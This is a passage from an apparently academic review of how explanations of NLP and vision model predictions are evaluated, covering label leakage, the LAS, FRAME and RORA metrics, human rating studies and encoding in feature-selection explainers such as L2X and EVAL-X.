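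Testing on a changed version of the same input reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. One of Hase and Bansal's reviews praised "a bittersweet film", and Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as the condition for the model's positive prediction. The altered review said "teary" instead, so the rule didn't apply to it, even if it was accurate for the original. Only 7 of 13 responses were correct after participants had seen explanations from the various methods.

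Pruthi and colleagues would not regard this as a flaw. They follow Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's theory of human reasoning, which holds that explanations communicate how someone makes decisions so that others can anticipate future ones. On this view, a reason that never applies again has little value. This seems right for someone who will rely on a model many times, but less convincing for someone who wants to know why a model refused their loan and may care only about that decision.

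Yanda Chen and colleagues also hold that an ideal explanation should generalize, but they don't treat a narrow explanation as a wrong one. If an explanation can't settle a question, they count that question as unsimulatable and leave it out of the precision score. Narrowness lowers the generality score instead. Student training has no such rule, so a narrow explanation scores lower there.

Hase and Bansal acknowledge that their choice of examples may have put some methods at a disadvantage. LIME and Anchor include procedures for picking a small set of examples that covers the range of inputs well, which might have helped participants on new inputs. Hase and Bansal didn't use these procedures because the other methods had no equivalent and it wasn't clear that the procedures would work for text.

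A simulator may also fail on a changed input because it lacks a fact, even though the model's reason still applies. Suppose a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because a hummingbird weighs 2 grams and a pea weighs 1. A changed question asks whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The simulator knows that the model compares weights, but has to guess what weight the model would assign to a dollar bill. Yanda Chen and colleagues let simulators use ordinary human knowledge in such cases, because finding out what the model believes would take too long. Mayne and colleagues criticize this example and prefer to keep the changed inputs close to the original. But changes can also be too small to be useful. Hong and Roth found that when a new question nearly paraphrased the old one, many participants simply predicted the same answer and were right, so the explanation could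 add little.

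## Treating a revealed answer as no fault

Training students, teaching people and changing the inputs all take effort to stop an explanation from revealing the label. There is a good case that this effort is misplaced, because an explanation ought to point to the label it explains. If so, leakage is not a defect, and scores don't need to correct for it.

### The case for explanations that point to their label

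A complete argument includes its conclusion. Adding "so the ball would not be full of air" to "Air cannot stay in any object that has a hole in it" improves the explanation, because the reader no longer has to work out the last step. Sometimes a writer can't state the reason without naming the label. One CommonsenseQA question asks in what Spanish-speaking North American country you can get a great cup of coffee, and the CoS-E rationale is "Mexico is one of the largest coffee production country." Sun and colleagues point out that a reader could pick "mexico" from this sentence without seeing the question. But the sentence is also a reason for the answer, and it wouldn't be one if it left out Mexico.

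People who use explanations also tend to know the label already. A bank customer, for example, learns that the bank has refused the loan before reading why, so the explanation can't leak the decision. A simulation test hides the label only because the simulator has to predict it.

An explanation that doesn't point to its label is often bad, like the explanations from MT-RE that misled the simulator. Even a true statement fails as an explanation if it supports two options equally, because the reader still can't tell why the model chose one over the other.

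Hase and colleagues accept much of this, writing that leakage doesn't make an explanation bad and that the explanation's content matters more. Sun and colleagues agree for human readers, but think leakage matters when researchers use rationales to train a model. Both papers treat leakage as harmless to readers, which is weaker than the claim that an explanation must point to its label.

### Association as a condition for faithfulness

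The stronger claim comes from work on faithful rationales, which accurately represent how a model reached its decision. In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) studied T5 models that output a label and a rationale together. Such a model is large enough to learn to answer questions and to imitate human rationales as separate skills, so it could choose a label by one process and write a plausible rationale by another. A faithful rationale must depend on whatever produces the label. Wiegreffe and colleagues call this link label-rationale association, and treat it as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

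They compared the joint model with a pipeline in which one T5 writes a rationale from the question and a second T5 picks a label from that rationale. The first T5 is not given labels in training, so it has to predict which answer its rationale should support. The table shows how often a T5 that reads only the rationale (and the answer options, for CoS-E) picks the gold label.

| Source of the rationale | e-SNLI | CoS-E 1.0 | CoS-E 1.11 |
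|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 97.67% | 84.84% | 68.63% |
| Joint model | 90.52% | 62.00% | 53.15% |
| Pipeline | 89.11% | 53.47% | 45.45% |

Wiegreffe and colleagues count a higher figure in the rationale's favor. LAS uses almost the same measurement to classify an explanation as leaking.

The joint model chose the gold label 90.81% of the time on e-SNLI, and 64.84% and 55.61% on the two versions of CoS-E. The figures for its rationales are within three points of these. One would expect this if nearly every rationale revealed the label the model had chosen, whether right or wrong. Revealing the chosen label also makes RQ hard to interpret. RQ is the explanation gain for the gold label, which Wiegreffe and colleagues use to score rationale quality. On CoS-E 1.0, the joint model's rationales scored −6.21, against 21.26 for human ones. Wiegreffe and colleagues acknowledge that a low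 score can mean either a poor rationale or a good rationale for a wrong answer.

"Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales" argues that a rationale shouldn't be expected to reveal the label without the question. For example, one question asks what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, and the human rationale is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." This rationale makes most sense when read with the question. A T5 model given both the question and the human rationale beat one given only the rationale by 1.05 points on e-SNLI, 5.58 on CoS-E 1.0 and 12.21 on CoS-E 1.11.

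To test whether the joint model's labels and rationales are associated, they first added random noise to its numerical representation of the input. If the label holds up under the same noise that degrades the rationale, or the reverse, the two can't be strongly linked. On CoS-E 1.0, the model's accuracy fell most as the variance of the noise rose from 15 to 20, and the quality of its rationales was lowest at 20. The other datasets gave similar results, so the model passed this test, which they call robustness equivalence.

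The test is easy to pass. With noise of variance 20, the model could no longer name a valid answer to the hamburger question, and its explanation was "a hamburger is a hamburger". Noise that strong would probably ruin any two outputs of the same model, even if neither depended on the other.

The other test, feature importance agreement, checks whether the same input words matter to both the label and the rationale. Wiegreffe and colleagues used the model's gradients to find the words that most affected the label, masked the top 10%, 20% or 30% of them, retrained the model and measured the quality of its rationales. They also did the reverse, masking the words that most affected the rationale and measuring the accuracy of the labels. On all three datasets, masking these words lowered performance more than masking random words did. CoS-E questions average only about 14 tokens, though, so the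 masked words may just be those that any task on the question would need.

*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) builds on this idea with a score called CC-SHAP, which compares how much each input token contributes to the answer and to the explanation. It again treats similarity between the two as necessary for faithfulness.

A model that gave its label and then repeated it as the rationale would probably pass all of these tests, because the repetition would change whenever the label changed and would depend on the same words in the question. Wiegreffe and colleagues claim only that T5 passes a "necessary sanity check".

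### FRAME and the label as the ideal rationale

FRAME goes further and makes consistency with the label something to maximize. It tests the metrics that score rationales. It is hard to say how consistent an arbitrary rationale is with a label, so Chan and colleagues use the task model's predicted label as a "reference rationale" and set three axioms for a good metric:

1. The reference rationale should get the highest score.
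2. The score should barely change when a paraphrase replaces the reference rationale, and should change a lot when a different label does. On e-SNLI, for example, the paraphrase of "contradiction" is "The hypothesis conflicts with the premise."
3. The reference rationale should score about the same however well the task model performs. Chan and colleagues varied the task model's size, the amount of training data and the share of wrong labels in it, and also compared questions the model got right with those it got wrong.

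They tested four versions of the explanation gain, each with a different simulator. Each cell in the table gives the figure for e-SNLI and then the figure for CoS-E 1.0, in percentage points. A good metric should have high figures in the first two columns and low figures in the last.

| Simulator | Score of the reference rationale | Change when a wrong label replaces it | Gap between right and wrong answers |
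|---|---|---|---|
| The task model itself | −7.27; −34.39 | 12.50; 26.91 | 6.81; 23.41 |
| Pretrained, learns gold labels | −1.70; 17.93 | 40.53; 83.09 | 20.18; 27.56 |
| Pretrained, learns the task model's labels | 9.10; 18.60 | 5.23; 15.09 | 32.97; 23.20 |
| Not pretrained, learns the task model's labels | 54.77; 23.83 | 40.83; 26.21 | 1.85; 5.37 |

The task model does badly as its own simulator because it already predicts its own labels perfectly, so a rationale can only lower its accuracy. RQ, the version that learns gold labels, fails the first axiom on e-SNLI, where the reference rationale brings no gain. The pretrained version that learns the task model's labels, which is the closest to the metric of Hase and colleagues, hardly reacts to a wrong label on e-SNLI. Both pretrained versions also fail the third axiom. The version without pretraining, which Chan and colleagues propose, does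 best on the first and third axioms but reacts much less than RQ to a wrong label on CoS-E.

It isn't clear that a simulation test should satisfy the third axiom. When the task model is wrong, a capable simulator tends to guess the correct answer and so mispredict the model's output, which means that seeing the model's label should help it more than usual. A simulator without pretraining guesses badly on every question, which may be why its scores vary so little.

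The first axiom can reward matching without understanding, as a small study with people shows. Five annotators simulated 50 CoS-E questions, once in plain English and once with every letter shifted by one, so that "hello" became "ifmmp". The cipher kept them from using what they already knew, to imitate a simulator without pretraining. Giving them the label as the rationale raised their accuracy by 51.6 points in plain English and 71.6 points in cipher. An annotator could get most of the ciphered questions right by matching the rationale to an identical option, without understanding either.

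Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a bare label reveals little about reasoning, and they note other limits. The simulator has to be a different model from the task model, so using the score means assuming that the two reason alike, and it is unclear what kind of training would justify that assumption. They recommend that future work move beyond consistency with the label.

### What crowd workers rated highly

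Hase and colleagues also collected human ratings of explanations for 200 questions from each of their two datasets. Workers on Mechanical Turk saw each question with five answers and an explanation for each, written by the four task models and a human annotator, in random order and without names. Three workers rated each set, scoring from 1 to 5 whether each explanation told them why its author had picked that answer. Hase and colleagues removed workers who gave high ratings to explanations that contradicted the answers they accompanied, which left 902 of the 1,200 responses.

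LAS did not track the ratings. Explanations with a gain of 1 should be the most useful, but among the leaking explanations for CommonsenseQA, those with a gain of −1 had an average rating of 2.39, those with 0 had 2.65, and those with 1 had 2.58. Explanations that made no difference to the simulator also had the highest average in the other three groups (non-leaking explanations for CommonsenseQA and both groups for SNLI), though most of the differences were within the margin of error.

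The simulator's accuracy was a better guide. The table gives the average rating of explanations by whether T5 predicted the task model's label correctly.

| What T5 saw | CommonsenseQA, wrong | CommonsenseQA, right | SNLI, wrong | SNLI, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and explanation | 2.34 | 2.60 | 2.85 | 3.22 |
| Input alone | 2.38 | 2.63 | 2.90 | 3.24 |
| Explanation alone | 2.44 | 2.58 | 3.02 | 3.21 |

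In a regression, leakage (a correct prediction from the explanation alone) was the strongest predictor of a high rating. Its coefficient was 0.21 for CommonsenseQA and 0.27 for SNLI (both p < .001), which are small effects on a scale from 1 to 5. The raw gap in ratings was smallest for this predictor, at 0.14 and 0.19. With a single yes-or-no predictor, the coefficient would equal the raw gap, so the regression must have included several predictors, presumably all three. Leakage is therefore the strongest predictor only after adjusting for the others.

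Human ratings of explanations may correlate with leakage because people value explanations that reveal the answer, and are right to, since good explanations usually do. Hase and colleagues give this as the reason the correlation didn't surprise them. Alternatively, raters may be easily fooled, because a sentence that names the answer sounds as if it supports it. Hase and colleagues also suggest that researchers may need very tightly controlled conditions to collect ratings that don't correlate with leakage.

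The instructions to workers make it hard to choose between these readings. Hase and colleagues told workers to give a low rating to any explanation that supported a different answer. T5 would usually fail to predict the label from such an explanation, so part of the correlation comes from workers following instructions. Workers were also supposed to mark down explanations that only repeated the answer, but the sample of a good explanation came close to doing that. The question was how you could have fun by yourself with no one around, the answer was "friend's house", and the good explanation was "friend's house is where you can have fun by yourself." This rationale is vacuous, but it was presented as good because anyone who believed it would pick "friend's house".

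People can tell a reason from a restatement of the answer when asked to compare them. When Sun and colleagues had workers choose between human and vacuous rationales for ECQA, the workers preferred the human ones by a wide margin. The vacuous rationales also stated the answer, so the workers can't have preferred the human ones for revealing it.

The same study shows how leakage can correlate with quality even if people don't value leakage. In a separate exercise, workers judged that 83.3% of ECQA rationales leaked the answer, compared with 43.3% of CoS-E rationales. Agreement between workers was low, but the gap is wide. ECQA rationales are also much more informative, so pooling the two datasets would make people appear to prefer leaking rationales even if they cared only about the information.

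### What an explanation is for

The main reply to this is that a restated answer makes the label more probable without explaining it. A doctor's note that a patient has flu is good evidence of flu, but it doesn't explain how the patient caught it. Likewise, "The answer is full of air" is evidence for the label but doesn't explain why the label is right.

This reply is a bigger problem for FRAME than for Wiegreffe and colleagues. They treat pointing to the label as a minimum requirement, so a restated answer meets it but still has to offer something more. FRAME treats consistency with the label as what a metric should maximize, which means no reason can improve on the restatement. RORA would fail FRAME's first axiom because, as intended, it gave bare answers the lowest scores of the four kinds of rationale it compared.

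The disagreement comes partly from different ideas of what explanations are for. Hase and colleagues think a central purpose is to help others understand the explainer's internal reasoning, and a restated answer doesn't do that. Wiegreffe and colleagues want an accurate record of how the model decided, which would help with debugging or finding hidden biases. They test whether the rationale is tied to that decision, and their tests would be useful even if readers learned nothing from the text. Chan and colleagues measure only whether a rationale fits its label, which they call a prerequisite for the other qualities people want.

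Someone who just wants the right answer has a different need. In *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023) had workers answer questions before and after reading a model's rationale. On StrategyQA, 17.83% of the rationales corrected a wrong answer, while in 35.00% of cases the workers were wrong after reading the rationale. How well a rationale supported the model's label was not an important factor in its usefulness, which Joshi and colleagues explain by noting that the label may be wrong. For example, one question asked whether 50 Cent gets along with Jeffrey Atkins, and the gold answer was no. The rationale described Atkins as a musician who had recorded with 50 Cent and had a reputation as a good friend. If the model had answered yes, this rationale would have helped a simulator predict that answer, but the workers who read it got the question wrong.

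## Can a restated answer be told apart from a good argument?

The four views differ first on whether a test can distinguish an explanation that restates the label from one that argues for it. LAS and RORA rely on this distinction. Training a student model on explanations avoids the need for it, and the distinction matters little to someone who thinks good explanations reveal the answer. Most of the evidence concerns LAS, which counts an explanation as leaking when the simulator can predict the label from the explanation alone.

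### An argument without its conclusion

One SNLI pair has a premise about a girl in a wool hat running while another person sits on the ground. The hypothesis is "A boy runs into a wall." If the task model labels the pair a contradiction, we can compare three explanations.

| Explanation | Gives a reason? | States the label? | Likely guess from the explanation alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences contradict each other. | No | Yes | Contradiction |
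| A girl is not a boy, so the sentences contradict each other. | Yes | Yes | Contradiction |
| A girl is not a boy. | Yes | No | Contradiction |

The last explanation came from ST-RA, a model that Hase and colleagues trained, and both T5 and a human simulator classed it as leaking. It is a sound argument that leaves out its conclusion. The simulator doesn't need to follow the argument, because explanations of the form "A is not a B" usually go with contradictions and "A is a B" with entailments, as Sia and colleagues point out. All three explanations would be in the leaking group, and each would probably have the same gain.

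The indicator can also class a bad explanation as leaking just because it names the label. One CommonsenseQA question asks where there is likely to be more than just a kosher restaurant, and the label is "new york city". The human-written explanation is "kosher restaurant is not in new york city." T5 predicted the label from this explanation, presumably because it names the option. The human simulator didn't, since the explanation seems to rule New York out.

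### How often people agreed with T5

To check T5 as a simulator, three of the paper's authors took its place for 600 cases. The cases came from both datasets, with explanations by human annotators or ST-RA. For each prediction, an author saw the input, the explanation or both, and no author saw the same case under two of these conditions. This took 1,800 responses and covered less than 1% of the data. Unlike T5, the authors had no training period.

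The table shows how often T5 and the authors could name the label from the explanation alone.

| | Authors could not | Authors could |
|---|---|---|
| T5 could not | 127 | 87 |
| T5 could | 45 | 341 |

They agreed on 468 cases, or 78%. If each had classed the same number of cases as leaking but chosen them at random, they would have agreed on about 56%. Hase and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.53, which they call strong, though the counts in the table give 0.51.

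The authors note that most of the disagreements are leaks that T5 missed. T5 classed 214 cases as non-leaking, but the authors named the right label in 87 of them. Some of these were probably lucky guesses, because with three options a person who learned nothing from the explanations would still be right in about 71 of the 214 cases. If the authors guessed blindly whenever an explanation revealed nothing, only about 24 of the 87 were real leaks.

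The sample also has a far larger share of non-leaking explanations than the datasets do. If T5 made errors at the same rates on 1,000 typical CoS-E explanations, it would class about 150 as non-leaking, and people could name the label in 61 of them. It would class the other 850 as leaking, and people would be unable to name the label in about 99 of those. So T5 would class as leaking more than half of the explanations that didn't give people the label.

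T5 and the authors agreed much less on the gain for single cases, with a rank correlation of 0.29. For T5, 159 cases had a gain of 1, meaning the explanation corrected its prediction. For the authors, only 50 of these had a gain of 1 and 104 had a gain of 0, often because they could already predict the label from the input. Of the 85 cases with a gain of −1 for T5, 56 had a gain of 0 for the authors, since explanations that confused T5 often didn't confuse them. The average gain over the 600 cases was 12.3 points for T5 and 8.0 for the authors.

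The authors are also an imperfect standard, since they predicted human labels with 70% accuracy on SNLI and 72% on CommonsenseQA. People were better than T5 at simulating human annotators, and T5 was better at simulating the task model, by an average of 12.83 points. A T5 score for a single explanation is therefore a poor guide to whether that explanation would help a person.

### Explanations written from the label alone

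Sia and colleagues tested more directly whether LAS can detect an explanation with no argument behind it. They used a version of e-SNLI in which an image replaces the premise, and had a GPT-2 model write explanations from the image, the hypothesis and the label. They then generated other explanations from only one of these inputs. A model that sees only the label can't give a reason specific to the image or the hypothesis, so at best it writes a sentence typical of explanations for that label.

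| What the explanation generator saw | LAS | Label-rationale association | Sia and colleagues' metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image, hypothesis and label | 0.047 | 0.788 | 0.126 |
| Label only | 0.068 | 0.630 | −0.245 |
| Hypothesis only | −0.035 | 0.561 | −0.200 |
| Image only | −0.063 | 0.298 | −0.055 |

LAS was highest for the explanations written from the label alone. The gap of 0.021, or 2.1 points, is smaller than the differences Hase and colleagues found between random seeds, so it isn't strong evidence that LAS systematically scores such explanations higher. It does suggest that LAS couldn't distinguish the two kinds.

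The association measure, which Sia and colleagues adapted from Wiegreffe and colleagues, ranked the full explanations first. Sia and colleagues' own metric also ranked them first. It rewrites the hypothesis according to the explanation and checks whether the task model's new label fits. For example, the explanation "The dog is an animal" changes "The dog is barking at the girl" to "The animal is barking at the girl". The metric works only when a researcher can turn the explanation into a logical substitution, and Sia and colleagues applied it only to natural language inference.

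### Bins, seeds and a different simulator

Hase and colleagues ran three robustness checks on LAS. The first replaced the two leakage groups with up to 100 bins, which barely changed the scores. As the number of bins grows, LAS approaches the integral of the gain over the probability of leakage. They recommend this check especially when the gain doesn't change linearly with leakage. However, the same T5 simulator supplies the probabilities for every bin, so the check can't show whether those probabilities measure leakage correctly.

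For the second, they retrained all the models, including the simulators and the models that write explanations, with two more random seeds. The paper's main results come from the first seed.

| Explanations | SNLI, seed 1 | SNLI, seed 2 | SNLI, seed 3 | CommonsenseQA, seed 1 | CommonsenseQA, seed 2 | CommonsenseQA, seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.31 | 1.68 | 5.34 | 14.73 | 15.46 | 16.16 |
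| ST-RA | 6.74 | 4.93 | 5.14 | 10.32 | 7.24 | 13.43 |
| MT-RA | 4.34 | 2.12 | 2.21 | −1.31 | 0.32 | 6.33 |
| ST-RE | 0.55 | 1.19 | 1.35 | 3.76 | 1.82 | 2.46 |
| MT-RE | −15.83 | −5.55 | −4.66 | −7.07 | −5.38 | −3.53 |

The four models rank in the same order for every seed on SNLI, and the order changes once on CommonsenseQA, where MT-RA overtakes ST-RE. The scores are less stable. MT-RE's score on SNLI ranges from −15.83 to −4.66 across seeds, although the published interval around −15.83, which doesn't include variation from retraining, is only ±1.81. The finding that ST-RA explains about as well as people also looks weaker on CommonsenseQA, where human explanations scored 2.7 to 8.2 points higher with all three seeds.

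The third check replaced T5 with RoBERTa-Large, another pretrained language model, on SNLI. The LAS of human explanations fell from 4.31 to −1.09 (±2.69), even though the explanations and labels were the same and only the simulator had changed. ST-RE fell from 0.55 to −0.44 and ST-RA from 6.74 to 4.74, but the task model had also changed for these two. None of the three RoBERTa scores is clearly different from zero. Hase and colleagues suggest that the two simulators may differ in pretraining, architecture or how efficiently they learn from examples. Someone using only RoBERTa wouldn't have found that human explanations help on SNLI.

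### What equal weighting does to a small group

Suppose a test has 10,000 cases and 97% of the explanations leak, the share estimated with T5 for human explanations in e-SNLI. The leaking explanations raise the simulator's accuracy by 8 points and the others lower it by 15. The simulator gets 776 more cases right in the first group and 45 fewer in the second, so the ordinary gain is 7.3 points. LAS is the average of 8 and −15, or −3.5 points.

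In this example, each non-leaking case counts about 32 times as much as a leaking one, so LAS is negative even though improvements outnumber losses by 17 to 1. LAS would be negative under any weighting that gave the non-leaking group more than about 35% of the total weight.

The best reason for fixed weights is that they prevent a model from scoring higher just by leaking more often, which could happen if each group counted in proportion to its size. But fixed weights needn't be equal. A researcher could give every model weights of 85% and 15%, close to the shares for human explanations in CoS-E, and the score in the example would then be 4.6. Since the choice of weights can change the sign of the score, researchers should also report the gain and number of cases in each group.

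### Controlling for something the explanation causes

LAS holds the leakage indicator fixed to isolate the effect of the explanation's content, but the content also affects the indicator. A clear argument is more likely to let the simulator predict the label from the explanation alone, so holding the indicator fixed may remove some of the effect that LAS should measure.

Nobody seems to have published this objection to LAS, but it follows from standard advice in causal inference. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives the rule of thumb not to condition on a variable that the treatment may have changed. For example, if a new drug saves some very weak patients, the survivors who took it will be weaker on average than the survivors who didn't. Comparing only the survivors could then make the drug look harmful.

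*Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) describes two problems that conditioning on such a variable can cause. If the treatment works partly through the variable, holding it fixed removes that part of the effect. If the variable and the outcome share a cause, holding it fixed can create an association that isn't causal. *Effects conditional on post-treatment events generated by independent mechanisms* (2026) notes that the second problem arises even in randomized trials, and even if the treatment has no effect on anyone.

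Whether the objection applies to LAS depends on what counts as the treatment. It doesn't apply if the treatment is showing the simulator an explanation, because the text already exists and T5's prediction from the explanation alone is the same whether or not T5 is given the explanation in the main test. The indicator is then a fixed property of the case, like the length of the question, so the gain in each group validly measures the effect of showing those explanations.

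Researchers mostly use LAS to compare different ways of writing explanations, though, and the method of writing does change the indicator. Let $G$ be the gain, and let $a$ and $a'$ be two methods. A comparison of their non-leaking groups measures

$$\mathbb{E}[G(a)\mid k(a)=0]-\mathbb{E}[G(a')\mid k(a')=0]$$

The first average covers the questions on which method $a$ didn't leak, and the second covers those on which method $a'$ didn't leak, so the two averages may cover different questions. *When AI Generates Covariates* (2026) proves a general result of this form for experiments that condition on a variable generated after the treatment, such as one taken from a conversation.

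This could make a better set of explanations score worse. For example, suppose a method writes explanations for 1,000 questions. The 800 that leak have a gain of 20 points. Of the 200 that don't leak, 100 have a gain of 20 points and 100 have a gain of zero, so their average gain is 10. The ordinary gain is 18 points, while LAS is the average of the two groups' gains, or 15.

Now suppose the method rewrites the 100 helpful non-leaking explanations as clearer arguments, which raises their gain from 20 points to 25. They are now so clear that the simulator can infer the label without the question, so they move to the leaking group. The ordinary gain rises to 18.5 points, and the leaking group's gain rises slightly to 20.6. But the non-leaking group now contains only the explanations with a gain of zero, so LAS falls to 10.3 even though no explanation has become less helpful.

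If the method had instead rewritten those 100 explanations as "The answer is C", LAS could have fallen by the same amount. That drop would be reasonable, because the arguments would be gone. The indicator gives the same result for both changes.

The best defense of LAS is that it may be right to exclude whatever helps the simulator without the question. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* describes the controlled direct effect, which is the effect that remains when an intermediate variable is held fixed, as often worth measuring. Excluding that help also fits Hase and colleagues' aim for explanations to inform the simulator "in the context of its input". If an explanation in the non-leaking group raises accuracy, it must help in combination with the question, which a bare restatement can't do.

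This is a good argument for looking at the non-leaking group's gain on its own. It is less convincing for comparisons between methods, because the textbook adds that even the estimate of a controlled direct effect is biased if the intermediate variable and the outcome share a cause. In LAS, one T5 model makes every prediction from the same text, so a tendency to predict a particular label would affect both the indicator and the gain. The argument also doesn't apply to the leaking group, whose gain makes up half the score.

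### What happens when the simulator is stronger

T5-Base is tiny by current standards, and a stronger simulator would change LAS. It could answer more questions without an explanation, which would leave less room for a gain. It could also infer the conclusions of more arguments, which would put more of them in the leaking group.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of the first effect. The study used language models of up to about 15 billion parameters to simulate text classifiers. The test cases were selected so that the classifier was right on half of them, so a simulator that always gave the gold label would score 50%. On several datasets, simulators given only a description of the task and the names of the classes scored above 70%, so they must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes without any information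 about the classifier. Explanations usually added little, and explicitly telling the simulator to imitate the classifier generally lowered its score.

The second effect would be worse for LAS. Given only StrategyQA's human-written facts about Chuck Norris and horses, a capable language model could probably guess that the question was whether he could ride a horse, and answer "True". The facts would then count as leaking, although they don't state the answer.

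With a very strong simulator, almost every explanation that supports its label would leak, except those that mean little without the question, such as "She arrived before he did." The rest of the non-leaking group would be mainly empty or misleading explanations. Half of LAS would then depend on how much these bad explanations lowered the simulator's accuracy, and the other half would be the ordinary gain for good arguments and restatements together.

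This remains a prediction, because there seem to be no published LAS scores for models from 2025 or 2026. The closest example is *How Interpretable are Reasoning Explanations from Prompting Large Language Models?*, which applied LAS to Llama 2's reasoning in 2024 but kept T5-Base as the simulator. On StrategyQA, the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions scored 15.97, 6.16 and 16.97. The scores come without confidence intervals, and the drop at 13 billion is about as large as the variation between seeds for MT-RE on SNLI. The paper justifies using LAS by stating that it correlates highly with human judgment, although Hase and colleagues found that it didn't track human ratings.

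The same paper shows how restating could raise LAS. For each question, the researchers generated ten chains of reasoning and chose one from those that led to the most common answer. Choosing at random gave a LAS of 11.87. Choosing the chain that shared the most key words with the question and answer gave 14.88, and also requiring that it follow logically from them gave 16.97. A vacuous rationale would do very well on both criteria, so we can't tell from the LAS scores whether the chosen chains were better arguments or simply restated more.

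One possible fix is to use a weak model for the leakage indicator and a strong one for the other two predictions. The weak model would be less likely to class an argument as a leak. Jiang and colleagues, who describe leaks and reasons as "deeply entangled" in ordinary language, use a weak model to find leaking words in RORA for a similar reason. But a weak model would also miss more paraphrases, such as "difficulty speaking" for "slurred speech", and a model that can recognize that paraphrase can probably also work out that a ball with a hole in it isn't full of air.

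## Can leakage be defined without a simulator?

Whether LAS counts an explanation as leaking depends on the simulator. Researchers who study feature-based explanations have instead defined leakage with probabilities. These explanations either show a few features of the input, such as words in a review or pixels in an image, or score each feature by its influence on the label. The definitions are exact and cover some well-hidden leaks, but they don't cover "The answer is C". Measuring leakage in real data also still requires a trained model.

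### Two coins that give away the label

Suppose an input consists of two fair coin flips, A and B, and the label is 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the coins show. An explainer shows coin A when the label is 1 and coin B when it is 0. A reader learns nothing about the label from how the coin landed, but can always infer it from which coin the explainer chose.

This is called encoding. The explanation's form, here the choice of which feature to show, gives information about the label beyond what the feature itself gives. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) give a medical example in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*. Their explainer shows the patient's height when pneumonia is likely and hair color when a cold is likely.

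Encoding also arises unintentionally. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) studied methods that train two models together, one to pick features and one to predict the gold label from them. One such method, L2X, picked a single pixel from each image of a handwritten digit in the MNIST dataset, and its predictor identified the digit correctly 96.0% of the time. One pixel carries very little information about a digit, but the model that picks it sees the whole image, so it can work out the digit and encode it in the pixel's position.

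Jethani and colleagues proved that the optimal solution for some of these methods does this. If the input determines the label, there are at least as many features as possible labels, and training penalizes each extra feature, the optimal solution shows at most one feature. MNIST has ten digits and 784 pixels, more than enough to encode each digit as a different pixel.

### How EVAL-X catches a code

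An evaluator that trains on the explanations themselves will learn the code, as L2X's predictor did. Jethani and colleagues therefore train their evaluator, EVAL-X, on inputs in which they hide each feature with probability one half, regardless of the input. Since chance decides which features it sees, the evaluator can learn only from their values. With perfect training, it gives the true probability of the label for any set of visible features. The score for an explainer is either the evaluator's accuracy on the explanations or its average log probability for the label:

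$$\text{EVAL-X}=\mathbb{E}\big[\log q(y\mid x_v=a)\big]$$

Here $v$ is the set of features shown, $a$ is the values of those features, and $q$ is the true distribution, which the evaluator estimates. In the coin example the evaluator is right half the time, as if it had seen no explanation.

On MNIST, accuracy for the single pixels L2X selected fell from 96.0% with L2X's own predictor to 11.4% with EVAL-X, close to chance for ten digits. Jethani and colleagues also used the random-hiding method to train an explainer, REAL-X, whose accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 86.7%. On chest X-rays, where the task was to detect an enlarged heart, accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0% for L2X and to 70.3% for REAL-X. Two radiologists ranked the explanations of four methods on 50 of the X-rays and almost always put REAL-X first, giving it an average rank of 1.08.

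### Leaking through the values shown

A feature's value can also mislead the reader if the explainer picks the feature to suit a label. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) examines "class-dependent" methods, which calculate feature scores for one chosen label and include the widely used SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM.

For example, suppose half of a clinic's patients are ill, and a blood test and a scan are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors. If both are positive, the patient has a 94% chance of being ill, and if they disagree, the chance is 50%. A doctor who uses both tests will be right 80% of the time, because the second test either confirms the first or creates a tie. Now suppose an explainer knows the true diagnosis and shows the doctor one test, choosing one that agrees with the diagnosis if it can. The test shown will be right 96% of the time, because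 it is wrong only when both tests are wrong.

One test can't really be more informative than both, so the extra accuracy must come from the explainer's knowledge of the diagnosis. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath describe label leakage as this kind of excess:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log F(y\mid x_{\text{top}(e(x,y))})\big]>\mathbb{E}\big[\log F(y\mid x)\big]$$

$F$ is the true distribution, $e(x,y)$ gives the feature scores calculated for the true label $y$, and "top" selects the highest-scoring features. In the clinic, the left side is −0.28 and the right side is −0.37.

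They prove that an explainer without access to the true label can't produce this excess on average. Using the task model's predicted label instead is therefore safer, but it can still make that label look too likely. Suppose the blood test is negative and the scan is positive, and the model breaks the tie by predicting illness. An explainer that looks for evidence for this prediction shows only the positive scan. The doctor, who knows that scans are right 80% of the time, thinks the patient has an 80% chance of being ill, when the chance is 50%.

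Their example is a discharge summary that gives a patient a 55% chance of readmission to hospital. If the explanation omits "denies" from "denies chest pain", the chance may look like 80%. They recommend methods that choose features to keep the probability of every label close to what the full input implies.

Their comparison finds no leak in the coin example because it uses only the values shown. Seeing that one coin landed heads gives the label a probability of 50%, the same as seeing both coins. They mention explanations whose shape encodes the label as a separate problem.

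### What the explainer's choice adds

Two papers from 2024 define the leak in the coin example directly. Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, compare the label's probability given the values shown with its probability given those values and the fact that this explainer chose to show them. An explainer has no label leakage if the two are always equal:

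$$p(y\mid x_v=a)=p(y\mid x_v=a,\;E_v=1)$$

In Puli and colleagues' notation, $E_v$ is 1 if the explainer shows exactly the features in $v$ and 0 otherwise. When the explainer shows coin A, the left side is 50% for either label, while the right side is 100% for label 1.

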